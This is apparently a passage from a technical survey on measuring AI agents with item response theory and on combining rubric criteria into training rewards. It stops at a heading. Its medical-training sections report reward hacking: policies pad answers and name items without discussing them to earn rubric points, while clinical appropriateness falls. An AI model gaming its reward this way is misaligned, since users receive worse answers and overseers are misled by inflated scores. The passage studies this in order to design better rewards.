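Running the same agent 20 times is not a substitute for testing 20 agents. Takayama and Shimizu explain that repeated queries can reduce noise but don't create new independent respondents. From 20 runs, we can estimate quite precisely how often one agent repairs the sales records, but we can't estimate the step's discrimination, which is how sharply success at the step rises with ability.

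Related models cause a similar problem. Suppose a table has 40 systems, five from each of eight model families, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 systems then estimate an average only as precisely as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, unrelated systems would.

Takayama and Shimizu calculate standard errors for item parameters by treating each system's whole row as one unit, and standard errors for abilities by treating each item's whole column as one unit. This allows for dependence within a row or column, but they warn that related models and dependent items still violate the assumptions. An evaluator of agents can use larger units by resampling whole model families for item parameters and whole tasks for abilities. The evaluator then refits the model to each resample and reports how much the estimates vary. With only eight families the intervals will be rough,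 but resampling by family avoids counting 40 related systems as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

Repeated runs are still useful if the table records them separately. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) combined several attempts at each command-line task into one result, counted as a pass if at least half succeeded. An agent that succeeds three times out of five then gets the same result as one that succeeds every time. The paper's conclusions were qualitatively the same when every attempt was used, but partial credit adds another reason to keep runs separate, because the steps of one run share that run's mistakes.

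### Checking the fit

Some checks test only the computation. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates parameters with four independent chains of random draws, then checks that the chains agree and contain enough effectively independent draws. Passing these checks means that the software has computed the statistical model's estimates correctly, but the model itself may still be bad. Before fitting anything, the paper also ranks the tested AI models by success rate and the items by how often they are solved. It then measures how far the results depart from the pattern that Rasch's model implies, in which stronger AI models do better on every item.

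Another check is to fit competing models and compare them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight benchmarks, and tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all of them. Ranking systems by the number of items they passed therefore lost information on these benchmarks. Adding a parameter for lucky guesses improved one common measure of fit on only one benchmark. Agent tasks might give different results, and a few dozen systems might be too few to tell the models apart.

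Individual rows and columns can also fit badly. A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be unusually cautious on only part of a safety test, and a statistic for improbable patterns detected at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. In an agent benchmark, such a pattern might come from a leaked solution or a tool that was down for part of the test, so someone should read the logs. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which builds tests for robots and other embodied agents, uses item estimates to flag items that seem to favour weaker models for a reviewer, without changing the benchmark score.

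### Why ten steps are not ten separate tests

Steps of one task share a context. The agent reads the same instructions, works with the same files, and carries its earlier mistakes forward. The effect on results can be large. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses ChainSWE, a benchmark of connected software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when each bug started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code.

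Ignoring the dependence between steps of the same task makes ability estimates look too precise. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks of ten steps each, and each step's difficulty roughly matches the agents' ability. Suppose also that, among agents of equal ability, verdicts on two steps of the same task have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of an agent's total is then 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 times what it would be if the steps were independent. Two agents that pass 55% and 45% of the steps differ by 0.40 on the ability scale.

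| | Steps treated as independent | Dependence included |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent verdicts | 200 | 43 |
| Standard error of one agent's ability | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Standard error of the difference between two agents | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The difference is less than one standard error in the corrected analysis, but two in the naive analysis, which many people would report as significant. Splitting every step in two would shrink the naive standard error further, even though the agents would have done no more work.

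The standard check is Yen's Q3, which *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) applies to university grades and defines as the correlation between two items' residuals. A residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the model gives an agent a 70% chance of repairing the records, the residual is 0.3 when the agent succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. When the residuals for repairing records and rebuilding tables tend to be high or low in the same runs, something other than general ability connects the two steps.

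*Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes Yen's approximation that independent items have an expected Q3 of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. For a test of only the four pipeline steps, that is −0.33, so a Q3 of zero could already indicate dependence. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* uses a common rule, taken from simulations by Christensen and colleagues, of investigating pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average.

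Separate questions usually pass this test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found an average Q3 of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, with about 1% of question pairs above the 0.2 cutoff. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0.2% of pairs exceeded the cutoff. These results are reassuring for question-and-answer benchmarks, but they aren't evidence about steps within a task.

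Criteria applied to the same answer are a closer comparison. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) calculates Q3 for pairs of rubric criteria, estimating the quality of each answer from the other criteria so that the pair can't influence it. With 48 runs the statistic is still biased, so the paper compares it with values from data simulated under the fitted model. This is sensible for agent benchmarks too, since most have small samples. The table should also cover many tasks. If it covers only one task, and all the steps in that task depend on each other equally, the fitted ability absorbs the dependence and Q3 can fail to detect it.

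### One item with several levels, or a term for each task

The *Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* merges two courses when their residuals are too strongly correlated, gives each student the rounded average of the two grades, and repeats this with a recalculated Q3 until no pair exceeds the threshold. For agent tasks, a sensible start is to merge all the steps of a task into one item whose level is the number of steps passed. Verhelst and Verstralen proved that the partial credit model suits such counts even when the steps depend on each other. In the example, the 200 pass/fail items become 20 items with 11 levels each, and the steps no longer count as separate evidence.

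This loses information about which steps an agent passed. It also leaves ten thresholds to estimate per task, and some levels may never occur. An evaluator with 30 systems could merge rare levels, use a prior, or, if all tasks have the same number of steps, assume the same spacing between levels for every task.

Testlet models keep the separate steps. A testlet is a group of related questions, such as several about one reading passage. With F for Rasch's curve, the model adds a term u for each combination of system i and task t:

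P(system i passes step j of task t) = F(θᵢ + uᵢₜ − bⱼ)

The terms average zero, and the model estimates how much they vary. Suppose u is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a step's difficulty equals the agent's ability. The chance of passing is then 73% on a task that suits the agent and 27% on one that doesn't. The average is still 50%, but the agent passes both of two such steps in the same task 30% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if the steps were independent.

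*Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related structure, with a general ability for each model plus an offset for each benchmark or metric. With an offset for each task instead of each benchmark, this would be very close to a testlet model for agents.

With only one run per task, u combines the agent's general skill with databases and the effect of events in that run, such as one bad command that ruined it. With several runs per task, the evaluator can separate the two by adding a second term for the run. If most of the variation is between runs, more runs will make the agent's score more precise, but if it is mostly between tasks, the evaluator needs more tasks.

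A testlet term also treats early and late steps alike, even though a mistake can ruin only the steps that come after it. For a strict chain of steps, the sequential model is a better choice because it treats steps the agent never reached as missing.

### From passed steps to completed tasks

The dependence between steps also determines what a partial score implies about completion. Take a task of n ordered steps in which the agent passes each step it reaches with probability p and stops at its first failure. It completes the task with probability pⁿ, and the average number of steps it passes is

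p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of passing each step | Full completion | Average steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 3.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.5 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the average number of steps completed by 30% and the number of tasks completed by 72%. Going from 0.70 to 0.80 adds more than one step on average, but the agent still fails nearly nine tasks in ten.

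Agents with the same completion rate can have very different partial scores. If the ten steps are independent and the agent can attempt all of them in any order, a 0.90 chance of passing each step gives an average of 9.0 steps passed, while the completion rate is still 0.35. If a single script determines whether all ten steps pass or fail together, the average is also 9.0 but the completion rate is 0.90. An evaluator therefore can't convert a partial score into a completion rate without knowing how the steps depend on each other.

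Longer checklists widen the gap between the share of checks passed and the share of tasks completed. Krsteski and colleagues found that requiring every check to pass can give near-zero task success even when many individual checks pass. HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 60 independent checks would pass all 60 on fewer than 5% of tasks.

### Comparing a long run with its separate stages

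A low completion rate on long tasks is often taken as a sign that agents lose track of what they are doing. It may only reflect the multiplication above. Peng and colleagues propose a way to tell the difference. The evaluator prepares a checkpoint at the start of each stage, with the earlier work done correctly, and measures the agent's chance q of passing the stage from there. Multiplying these chances gives the expected success rate for the whole task, which the evaluator compares with the success rate in uninterrupted runs:

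horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

In the paper's example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a clean checkpoint, so its expected success rate on the full run is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it completes only 10% of full runs, the residual is 1.41, meaning that it succeeds about a quarter as often as its separate results predict. A residual near zero means that ordinary compounding can explain the failures. A negative residual may mean that the agent recovers from mistakes or learns something useful during the run.

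Step probabilities have to be multiplied within each task before averaging across tasks. Suppose an agent passes each of ten steps with probability 0.85 on half of the tasks and 0.95 on the other half. Its expected completion rate is the average of 0.20 and 0.60, or 0.40. Raising the average step probability of 0.90 to the tenth power gives 0.35, which is too low and could hide part of a real gap.

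Estimates of the residual can be very uncertain. Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for independent trials:

variance = the sum over stages of (1 − q) / (mq) + (1 − P) / (MP)

Here m is the number of trials at a stage, P is the observed success rate, and M is the number of full runs. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, the variance in the example is 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. The 95% interval for the residual is about 0.5 to 2.3, so the shortfall could be between a factor of 1.7 and a factor of 10. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, so extra money should go to more full runs. Since trials on the same task aren't independent, Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks instead of relying on the formula.

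A positive residual shows that the agent does worse in the full run than its results from those particular checkpoints predict, but not why. The agent may be distracted by a long transcript or may have damaged its own files. But the checkpoint may also have helped it. Starting the pipeline agent at the repair step tells it that the fault has been found and where it is, and starting each stage separately may give the agent more total time. Grading errors can also contribute. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of verdicts from purpose-written tests and 32.4% of those from tests inherited from the original code changes. Errors at the higher rate could easily produce a small residual alone.

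To look for the cause, the evaluator has to change one thing at a time. Clearing the transcript without changing the database tests the effect of the history the agent sees, while repairing the database and keeping the transcript tests the effect of damaged data. Without such experiments, correlations are hard to interpret. In one benchmark of very long software tasks, none of the 71 runs whose history was compressed midway succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or struggling agents may have produced the long histories that needed compressing.

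The proposal is still mostly untested. Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, and none of the nine studies they compare carries out the whole procedure, though SWE-Milestone comes close. Its agents score roughly 80% or higher when they start each milestone from a correct version of the code, but at most 38% when they keep building on their own work. Nobody has combined the separate scores along the chains of dependent milestones, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to compounding alone.

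### Models that evaluators have fitted to agents

Ge and colleagues separate the contributions of the language model and the scaffold in coding benchmarks by giving each its own ability:

P(success) = F(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

If a model has an ability of 1.0, its scaffold has an ability of 0.5, and the task has a difficulty of 1.0, the chance of success is F(0.5), or 62%. A scaffold with an ability of 1.0 would raise it to 73%. Different leaderboards rarely test the same combinations of model and scaffold, but they often share one or the other, so separate abilities for models and scaffolds can link the leaderboards on one scale.

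Ge and colleagues tested the method by predicting results for combinations of model and scaffold that were not in the training data, though each model and each scaffold appeared there in other combinations. They measured the chance that the method ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 0.930, compared with 0.852 for using each task's average success rate and 0.949 for a statistical model fitted to all the results. Adding the model's and scaffold's abilities therefore works well for these agents. Ge and colleagues caution that it may work less well as developers increasingly train models with their own specialised scaffolds.

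This model handles pass/fail results. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, such as measures of translation quality, Liao and colleagues assume that the log-odds of the score follow a normal distribution:

ln(score / (1 − score)) ~ Normal(aθ − b, σ²)

They tested their framework with 70 language models on question answering, summarisation and translation, and got stable ability estimates from 3% of the items. Agent scores are harder to fit because many are exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. Replacing 1 with 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.6, and replacing it with 0.999 gives 6.9, so this arbitrary choice could noticeably change the estimated ability of any agent that finishes tasks.

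Takayama and Shimizu's method avoids this problem. It requires only that the average score follow the two-parameter curve, and it accepts any score from 0 to 1. They developed it for the probabilities that language models assign to correct answers, so it would need testing on partial credit. Keeping the finer score may not help. In *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, pass/fail scores predicted held-out results better than continuous ones did, probably because the models' answer probabilities were noisy. Scores from verified steps may be less noisy, and an evaluator can easily run the same comparison to check whether they predict better than pass/fail.

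A search of arXiv found no agent benchmark that fits a graded response or partial credit model to its own checkpoints, though several papers come close. Choi and colleagues fitted the graded response model to AI graders. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) calibrated a partial credit model on people's survey answers and used it to score answers from language models. *Embodied-BenchForge* tests agents but fits a pass/fail model. Ge and colleagues name the graded response and partial credit models as natural extensions of their work.

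Krsteski and colleagues kept the individual checks, so some of the data already exist. For TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, they have 541 checks on 175 tasks and results from 18 agents. If each check were worth one point, fitting a partial credit model would mean estimating 541 thresholds from at most 3,150 task scores (one run per agent and task), or about six scores per threshold. That is too few without strong priors or shared thresholds, so a useful first attempt would probably need several times as many agents.

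## Combining the steps into one score

After the grader judges each step, a rule combines the verdicts into one score. The rule determines the amount of compensation, meaning how much the points earned on some steps make up for failing another.

Suppose an evaluator scores the pipeline job on four steps. The critical step, repairing the damaged sales records, is worth 0.4. Restarting the nightly job, telling the shops that the totals are ready, and writing a report on the repair are easy and worth 0.2 each. Run A completes the three easy steps but leaves the records wrong, and scores 0.6. Run B only repairs the records, and scores 0.4. The company would surely prefer B, because someone can finish the other steps in a few minutes, whereas the agent in A has told the shops to rely on wrong totals.

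### What six rules give the two runs

In these formulas, sᵢ is the score on step i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

- **Weighted sum:** R = w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n. Compensation is unlimited.
- **Product:** R = s₁ × … × s_n. One zero makes the whole score zero.
- **Minimum:** R = the lowest sᵢ. The run is as good as its worst step.
- **Prerequisite gating:** the weighted sum, but with each sᵢ first multiplied by the scores of the steps that step i depends on.
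- **Groups that must hold together:** the evaluator divides the steps into groups, multiplies the scores within each group, and adds up the results, weighting each group by the total weight of its steps.
- **Item response estimate:** R = the quality that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, given each step's difficulty and discrimination.

The item response estimates assume a difficulty of −1 for the easy steps and 2 for the critical step. They use a bell-shaped prior for quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian response curve, which is explained below. The estimates are positions on an ability scale, so only their order can be compared with the other rows.

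| Rule | Run A (three easy steps) | Run B (critical step only) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product or minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Easy steps count only after the repair | 0 | 0.40 |
| Groups: repair and report; restart and message | 0.40 | 0 |
| Item response estimate, all discriminations 1 | 0.39 | −0.52 |
| Same, but critical step has discrimination 2 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

If each step is scored pass or fail, the product and the minimum both amount to all-or-nothing scoring. They differ when steps can earn fractions. A run that scores 0.9 on each of four steps has a minimum of 0.9 and a product of 0.66. With 27 such steps, about the average for *OSWorld 2.0*, the minimum is still 0.9 but the product is 0.06. The minimum also ignores improvement at every step but the weakest, which makes more sense for a chain of reasoning than for a list of separate jobs.

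No grouping can put B ahead of A in this example. If the critical step shares a group with an easy one, B hasn't completed that group and gets nothing. If the critical step is alone, A still gets all the easy points. But grouping does increase how much A would gain by repairing the records, from 0.4 under the sum to 0.6.

Giving the critical step more weight would also work here, but that step would need more than half the total weight. On a rubric with 30 criteria, this would leave the other 29 with little influence, and two criteria can't both carry more than half the weight.

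### How far a gate should reach

A gate can cancel the whole score, the score for one part of the task, or only the steps that depend on the one that failed. Yu and colleagues' RLR³ method cancels the whole score, setting the reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise the reward is the ordinary weighted sum. Every run that fails an essential criterion gets the same zero, so the reward doesn't show which runs came closer to passing.

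*RUBAS* (2026), a rubric reward for agent safety, divides the rubric into dimensions, such as the agent's use of tools. If the agent violates one strict criterion, the whole dimension containing it gets a penalty score. The other dimensions still count, so the agent can make up some of the loss there.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, gate only the dependent criteria, and only partly. Before training, their method, GEAR, builds a graph for each question that shows which criteria depend on which. If pᵢ is the grader's probability that criterion i is met, the credited probability is

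qᵢ = pᵢ × (the product, over all prerequisites j, of qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

The retention factor λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without the prerequisite. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer doesn't apply to an answer that gives no medical advice. With λ = 0.2, run A would score 0.12, still below run B's 0.40.

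The benefit of a soft gate is clearest when the grader is unsure. Suppose a run completes all four steps, but the grader gives the repair a probability of only 0.4. A hard gate with a cutoff at 0.5 removes all the credit for the easy steps, while the soft gate keeps 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52% of it.

Lv and colleagues trained two small open models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks over three training runs:

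| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gating | Soft gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite removes credit for everything after it. This is less of a concern in the pipeline, where a program can compare the repaired records with the correct ones, so a hard gate may be fine there.

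### The weight a criterion really has

The weights in a rubric can also differ from the effective weights in the reward a policy receives. Some graders return a continuous score for each criterion, for example based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as the grader's answer. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's reward gain as its average score when the criterion is truly met minus its average score when it isn't. A criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain.

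If the grader gives each easy step 0.9 when it is met and 0.1 when it isn't, the gain for each is 0.8. If its scores for the critical repair step are much less certain, at 0.6 and 0.4, the gain for that step is 0.2. The repair step's effective weight is then 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, half the 0.16 of each easy step, although its rubric weight is twice as large.

Rescaling every criterion to the same gain made rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though the rescaling used the true labels. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's score. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers. The correct ranking in these tests was based only on the number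 of criteria each answer met, so the results show how to recover an equally weighted count from noisy scores, but not how much each criterion should matter.

### An estimate of quality as the reward

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* abandons the assigned points altogether. Its method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), treats each answer to a prompt like a test-taker and each criterion like a pass/fail question. Every answer has an unobserved quality z, and the probability that it meets a criterion is

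P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where a and b are the criterion's discrimination and difficulty. Φ is the Gaussian curve, which gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. It has nearly the same S-shape as Rasch's logistic curve. The reward is the most probable z, given all the verdicts and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Each prompt has its own rubric, so RRT has no earlier results from which to estimate the difficulties and must predict them. A language model turns the prompt and the criterion's wording into a list of numbers, and two small networks convert these into a and b. Predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with how often answers failed the criteria, so wording is a useful but rough guide to difficulty.

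During training, the method alternates between two calculations. It first holds a and b fixed, estimates the quality of each new answer and uses the estimates as GRPO rewards. It then holds the qualities fixed and adjusts the networks to fit the latest verdicts better. A criterion's difficulty can therefore fall as the policy improves.

### Why the shape of the curve can break a tie

Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2 and equal discriminations. One answer meets only the easy criterion, and another meets only the hard one. A logistic curve gives both answers the same estimate, as Rasch's model does.

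Each verdict pulls the estimate up or down, and the Gaussian and logistic curves differ in how strongly. Under the logistic curve, a pass pulls up by a(1 − P) and a failure pulls down by aP. Changing a failure to a pass therefore adds a to the total pull, whatever the step's difficulty. If all steps have the same discrimination, the estimate depends only on the number of passes.

Under the Gaussian curve, the same change adds

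a × φ(u) / (Φ(u) × (1 − Φ(u))), with u = a(z − b)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This amount is smallest when quality equals difficulty, and grows as the two move apart. An unexpected pass or failure therefore counts for more. In the example, the answer that met only the hard criterion gets an estimate of 0.62 and the other gets 0.43, while the logistic curve gives both 0.28.

The choice of curve can reverse the order of runs A and B. In the last row of the first table, the Gaussian estimate puts B ahead. With the same discriminations, a logistic estimate would put A ahead, because A's three easy passes have a total discrimination of 3 and B's one pass has 2. But for any fixed parameters, meeting an extra criterion never lowers a run's score if its other verdicts stay the same.

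When discriminations were equal, the Gaussian curve separated 83.3% of the answer pairs with equal counts on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset, while the logistic curve separated none. More separation gives GRPO more to learn from, but it isn't clear that the extra distinctions are right. The fitted Gaussian and logistic models ranked met criteria above unmet ones almost equally well, scoring 80.6% and 80.5% on the medical data and 84.2% and 84.1% on the science data. The tie-breaks therefore come mostly from an assumption about how surprising rare verdicts are, and there is almost no support for it in the data.

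The researchers also hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. When ranking answers on the same criterion, RRT and the plain share of other criteria met both scored 65.8%, where guessing gives 50%. RRT did better when the test mixed different criteria, because knowing which ones are hard helps a lot there.

### Choosing which criteria to grade

An item response model can also estimate how useful a verdict will be before anyone pays for it. Fisher information measures how sharply a verdict is expected to distinguish one quality from another close to it. Formally, it is the expected square of the slope of the log-probability of the verdict, as quality changes. For the Gaussian curve, it is

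I(z) = a² × φ(u)² / (P × (1 − P))

Information is highest when the answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. With a discrimination of 1, it peaks at 0.64 and falls to 0.13 when quality is two units above or below the difficulty. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak. When criteria are locally independent, the total information is the sum of the information from each criterion, and the standard error of the quality estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of that total.

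RRT adds up each ungraded criterion's information over all the answers to the prompt and grades the criterion with the highest total. It then updates the quality estimates and repeats this until the budget runs out. Adaptive tests for people choose the next question in the same way.

### What the quality estimate achieved

The main experiments trained small open models on four sets of prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and GPT-5.5 as the grader. The table shows the average percentage of criteria met on unseen prompts:

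| Policy | Untrained | Weighted sum | RRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 49.5 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

RRT gained 1.7 points over the weighted sum on the first model, lost 0.2 on the second and gained 0.1 on the third. Each condition had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover only variation between prompts, so some or all of the 1.7-point gain could be luck. On the first model, RRT's lead was larger on hard criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands from the medical and science data. Rubric rewards often encourage padding, but RRT produced shorter answers than the weighted sum in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

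Grading half the criteria cut grading requests by 49% and the total time per training step by about a quarter. With a version of RRT whose networks stayed fixed during training, the average share of available points was 75.2% when every criterion was graded, 74.9% when 80% were graded and 73.9% when half were graded. The older method, a weighted sum, reached 73.8% with full grading. RRT with half the grading therefore matched the weighted sum but lost almost all of its gain over it.

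The method handles only met-or-unmet verdicts and assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality. It would have trouble with a rubric that rewards both thoroughness and brevity, because answers that do better on one would tend to do worse on the other. Success was measured mainly by the share of criteria met, so these results don't show whether people would prefer the answers. In a test with simulated grader errors, RRT did slightly worse than a plain count when the grader was lenient towards longer answers, which is the sort of error that training can exploit.

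### Higher coverage and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether answers improve when a policy earns more rubric points. It trains Qwen3-4B on medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria, then reports two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by practising doctors and not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

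Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the pattern was the same in each run. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the two criteria from doctors. One criterion was that the response should not bury the referral in so much text that the parent might not act on it.

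DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading for both measures. On a set of answers labelled by doctors, it agreed with them nearly as well as the average doctor did (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). When it compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the medical comparisons it could decide consistently. GPT-5.6-luna, from another company, did so in 93.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to criteria missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the points.

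### Changing one thing at a time

The controls are the strongest part of the evidence. All the rows below describe the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
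| Sum, with a strong penalty for departing from the untrained model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely affected appropriateness, and tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it did so by preventing the policy from learning much. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and asking the grader for one overall mark from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7.

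The overall mark worked well, which suggests that strict groups aren't essential. A version of ProRubric that gives partial credit within each group also did about as well as the strict one, at 36.3. None of the three methods gives points for a criterion on its own. However, the grader in the grouped versions read several criteria together and returned one verdict, so the controls changed the grader's task as well as the arithmetic. Multiplying separate verdicts by computer would have better isolated the effect of the adding rule.

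Missing criteria also affected the results. When the researchers kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as high as with grouping. ProRubric with the same addition reached 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the doctors' criteria measure, but that resemblance is a good reason to include it when designing a rubric.

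### Finding the incentive before training

The researchers also found a cheap way to predict the problem. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
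| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If the effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points under the weighted sum. Under ProRubric, the same two edits cancel out. That is a big improvement, but an answer without its key advice should lose far more than 2.2 points. Evaluators can run the same test on any rubric before training on it, by deleting the most important part of some good answers and checking that the reward falls sharply.

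### Groups with failure clauses

ProRubric turns a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of the work. In one example, about a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. A language model writes the groups once, before training, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. The model also writes a failure clause for each group to cover faults missing from the original criteria. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it treats the situation as non-urgent.

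If the criteria in a group are independent, each percentage point added to the chance of meeting one of them raises the expected score, out of 100, by the group's weight times the chance of meeting all the others. Suppose the pipeline policy writes a good report 90% of the time but repairs the records only 10% of the time, and the two steps form a group worth 0.6. Raising the chance of a good report by one percentage point adds 0.06 points to the expected score, while the same rise for the repair adds 0.54. Under the weighted sum, these increases would add 0.2 points for the report and 0.4 for the repair.

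Treating the whole medical checklist as a single group gave about the same appropriateness as ProRubric but lower coverage (33.5). With this grouping, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sampled sets, and those sets gave GRPO no training signal.

Even with ProRubric, training lowered the model's appropriateness from 54.1 to 36.8. Points still add up across groups, so extra material can still raise the total, and the answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. Grouping slowed the decline in appropriateness but did not stop it. In a repeat of the training with regular checks, appropriateness under ProRubric was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 after 300.

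Ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers did better in medicine than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's, so someone who cares only about medical answers might reasonably skip the rubric reward. But fine-tuning lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions by 5.1 points, while ProRubric raised it by 2.8.

### Where adding points did less harm

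The damage depends on the kind of work. To compare domains, the researchers scored answers on four general qualities: dealing with the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, avoiding needless material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. These are changes from the untrained model:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
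| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In medicine, just naming an item earned 32% as much credit as adding substantive content that wasn't requested. In science, naming an item earned no detectable credit because the criteria required steps such as deriving a particular energy. The policy still earned points by adding correct but unrequested material, which made its answers less focused.

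It is debatable whether the science answers really got worse. In direct comparisons with the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the weighted-sum policy in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it favored completeness over brevity. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 pairs and the weighted-sum policy in 15, with the rest tied or inconsistent. Both graders preferred the weighted-sum policy in dialogue and writing. On ResearchQA, where good answers need broad coverage, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

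Grouping the unchanged criteria also recovered little in science, so rewriting the criteria seems to matter more there than the rule for adding them up. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, while the others averaged 27 to 32. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric. Nobody has explained why writing improved.

For agent tasks, the medical result is a reason to be wary of long lists of checks that are easy to satisfy. It applies less to a short list of necessary steps that a program can verify, because a policy can add little just to collect points.

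### Weighting tests by difficulty

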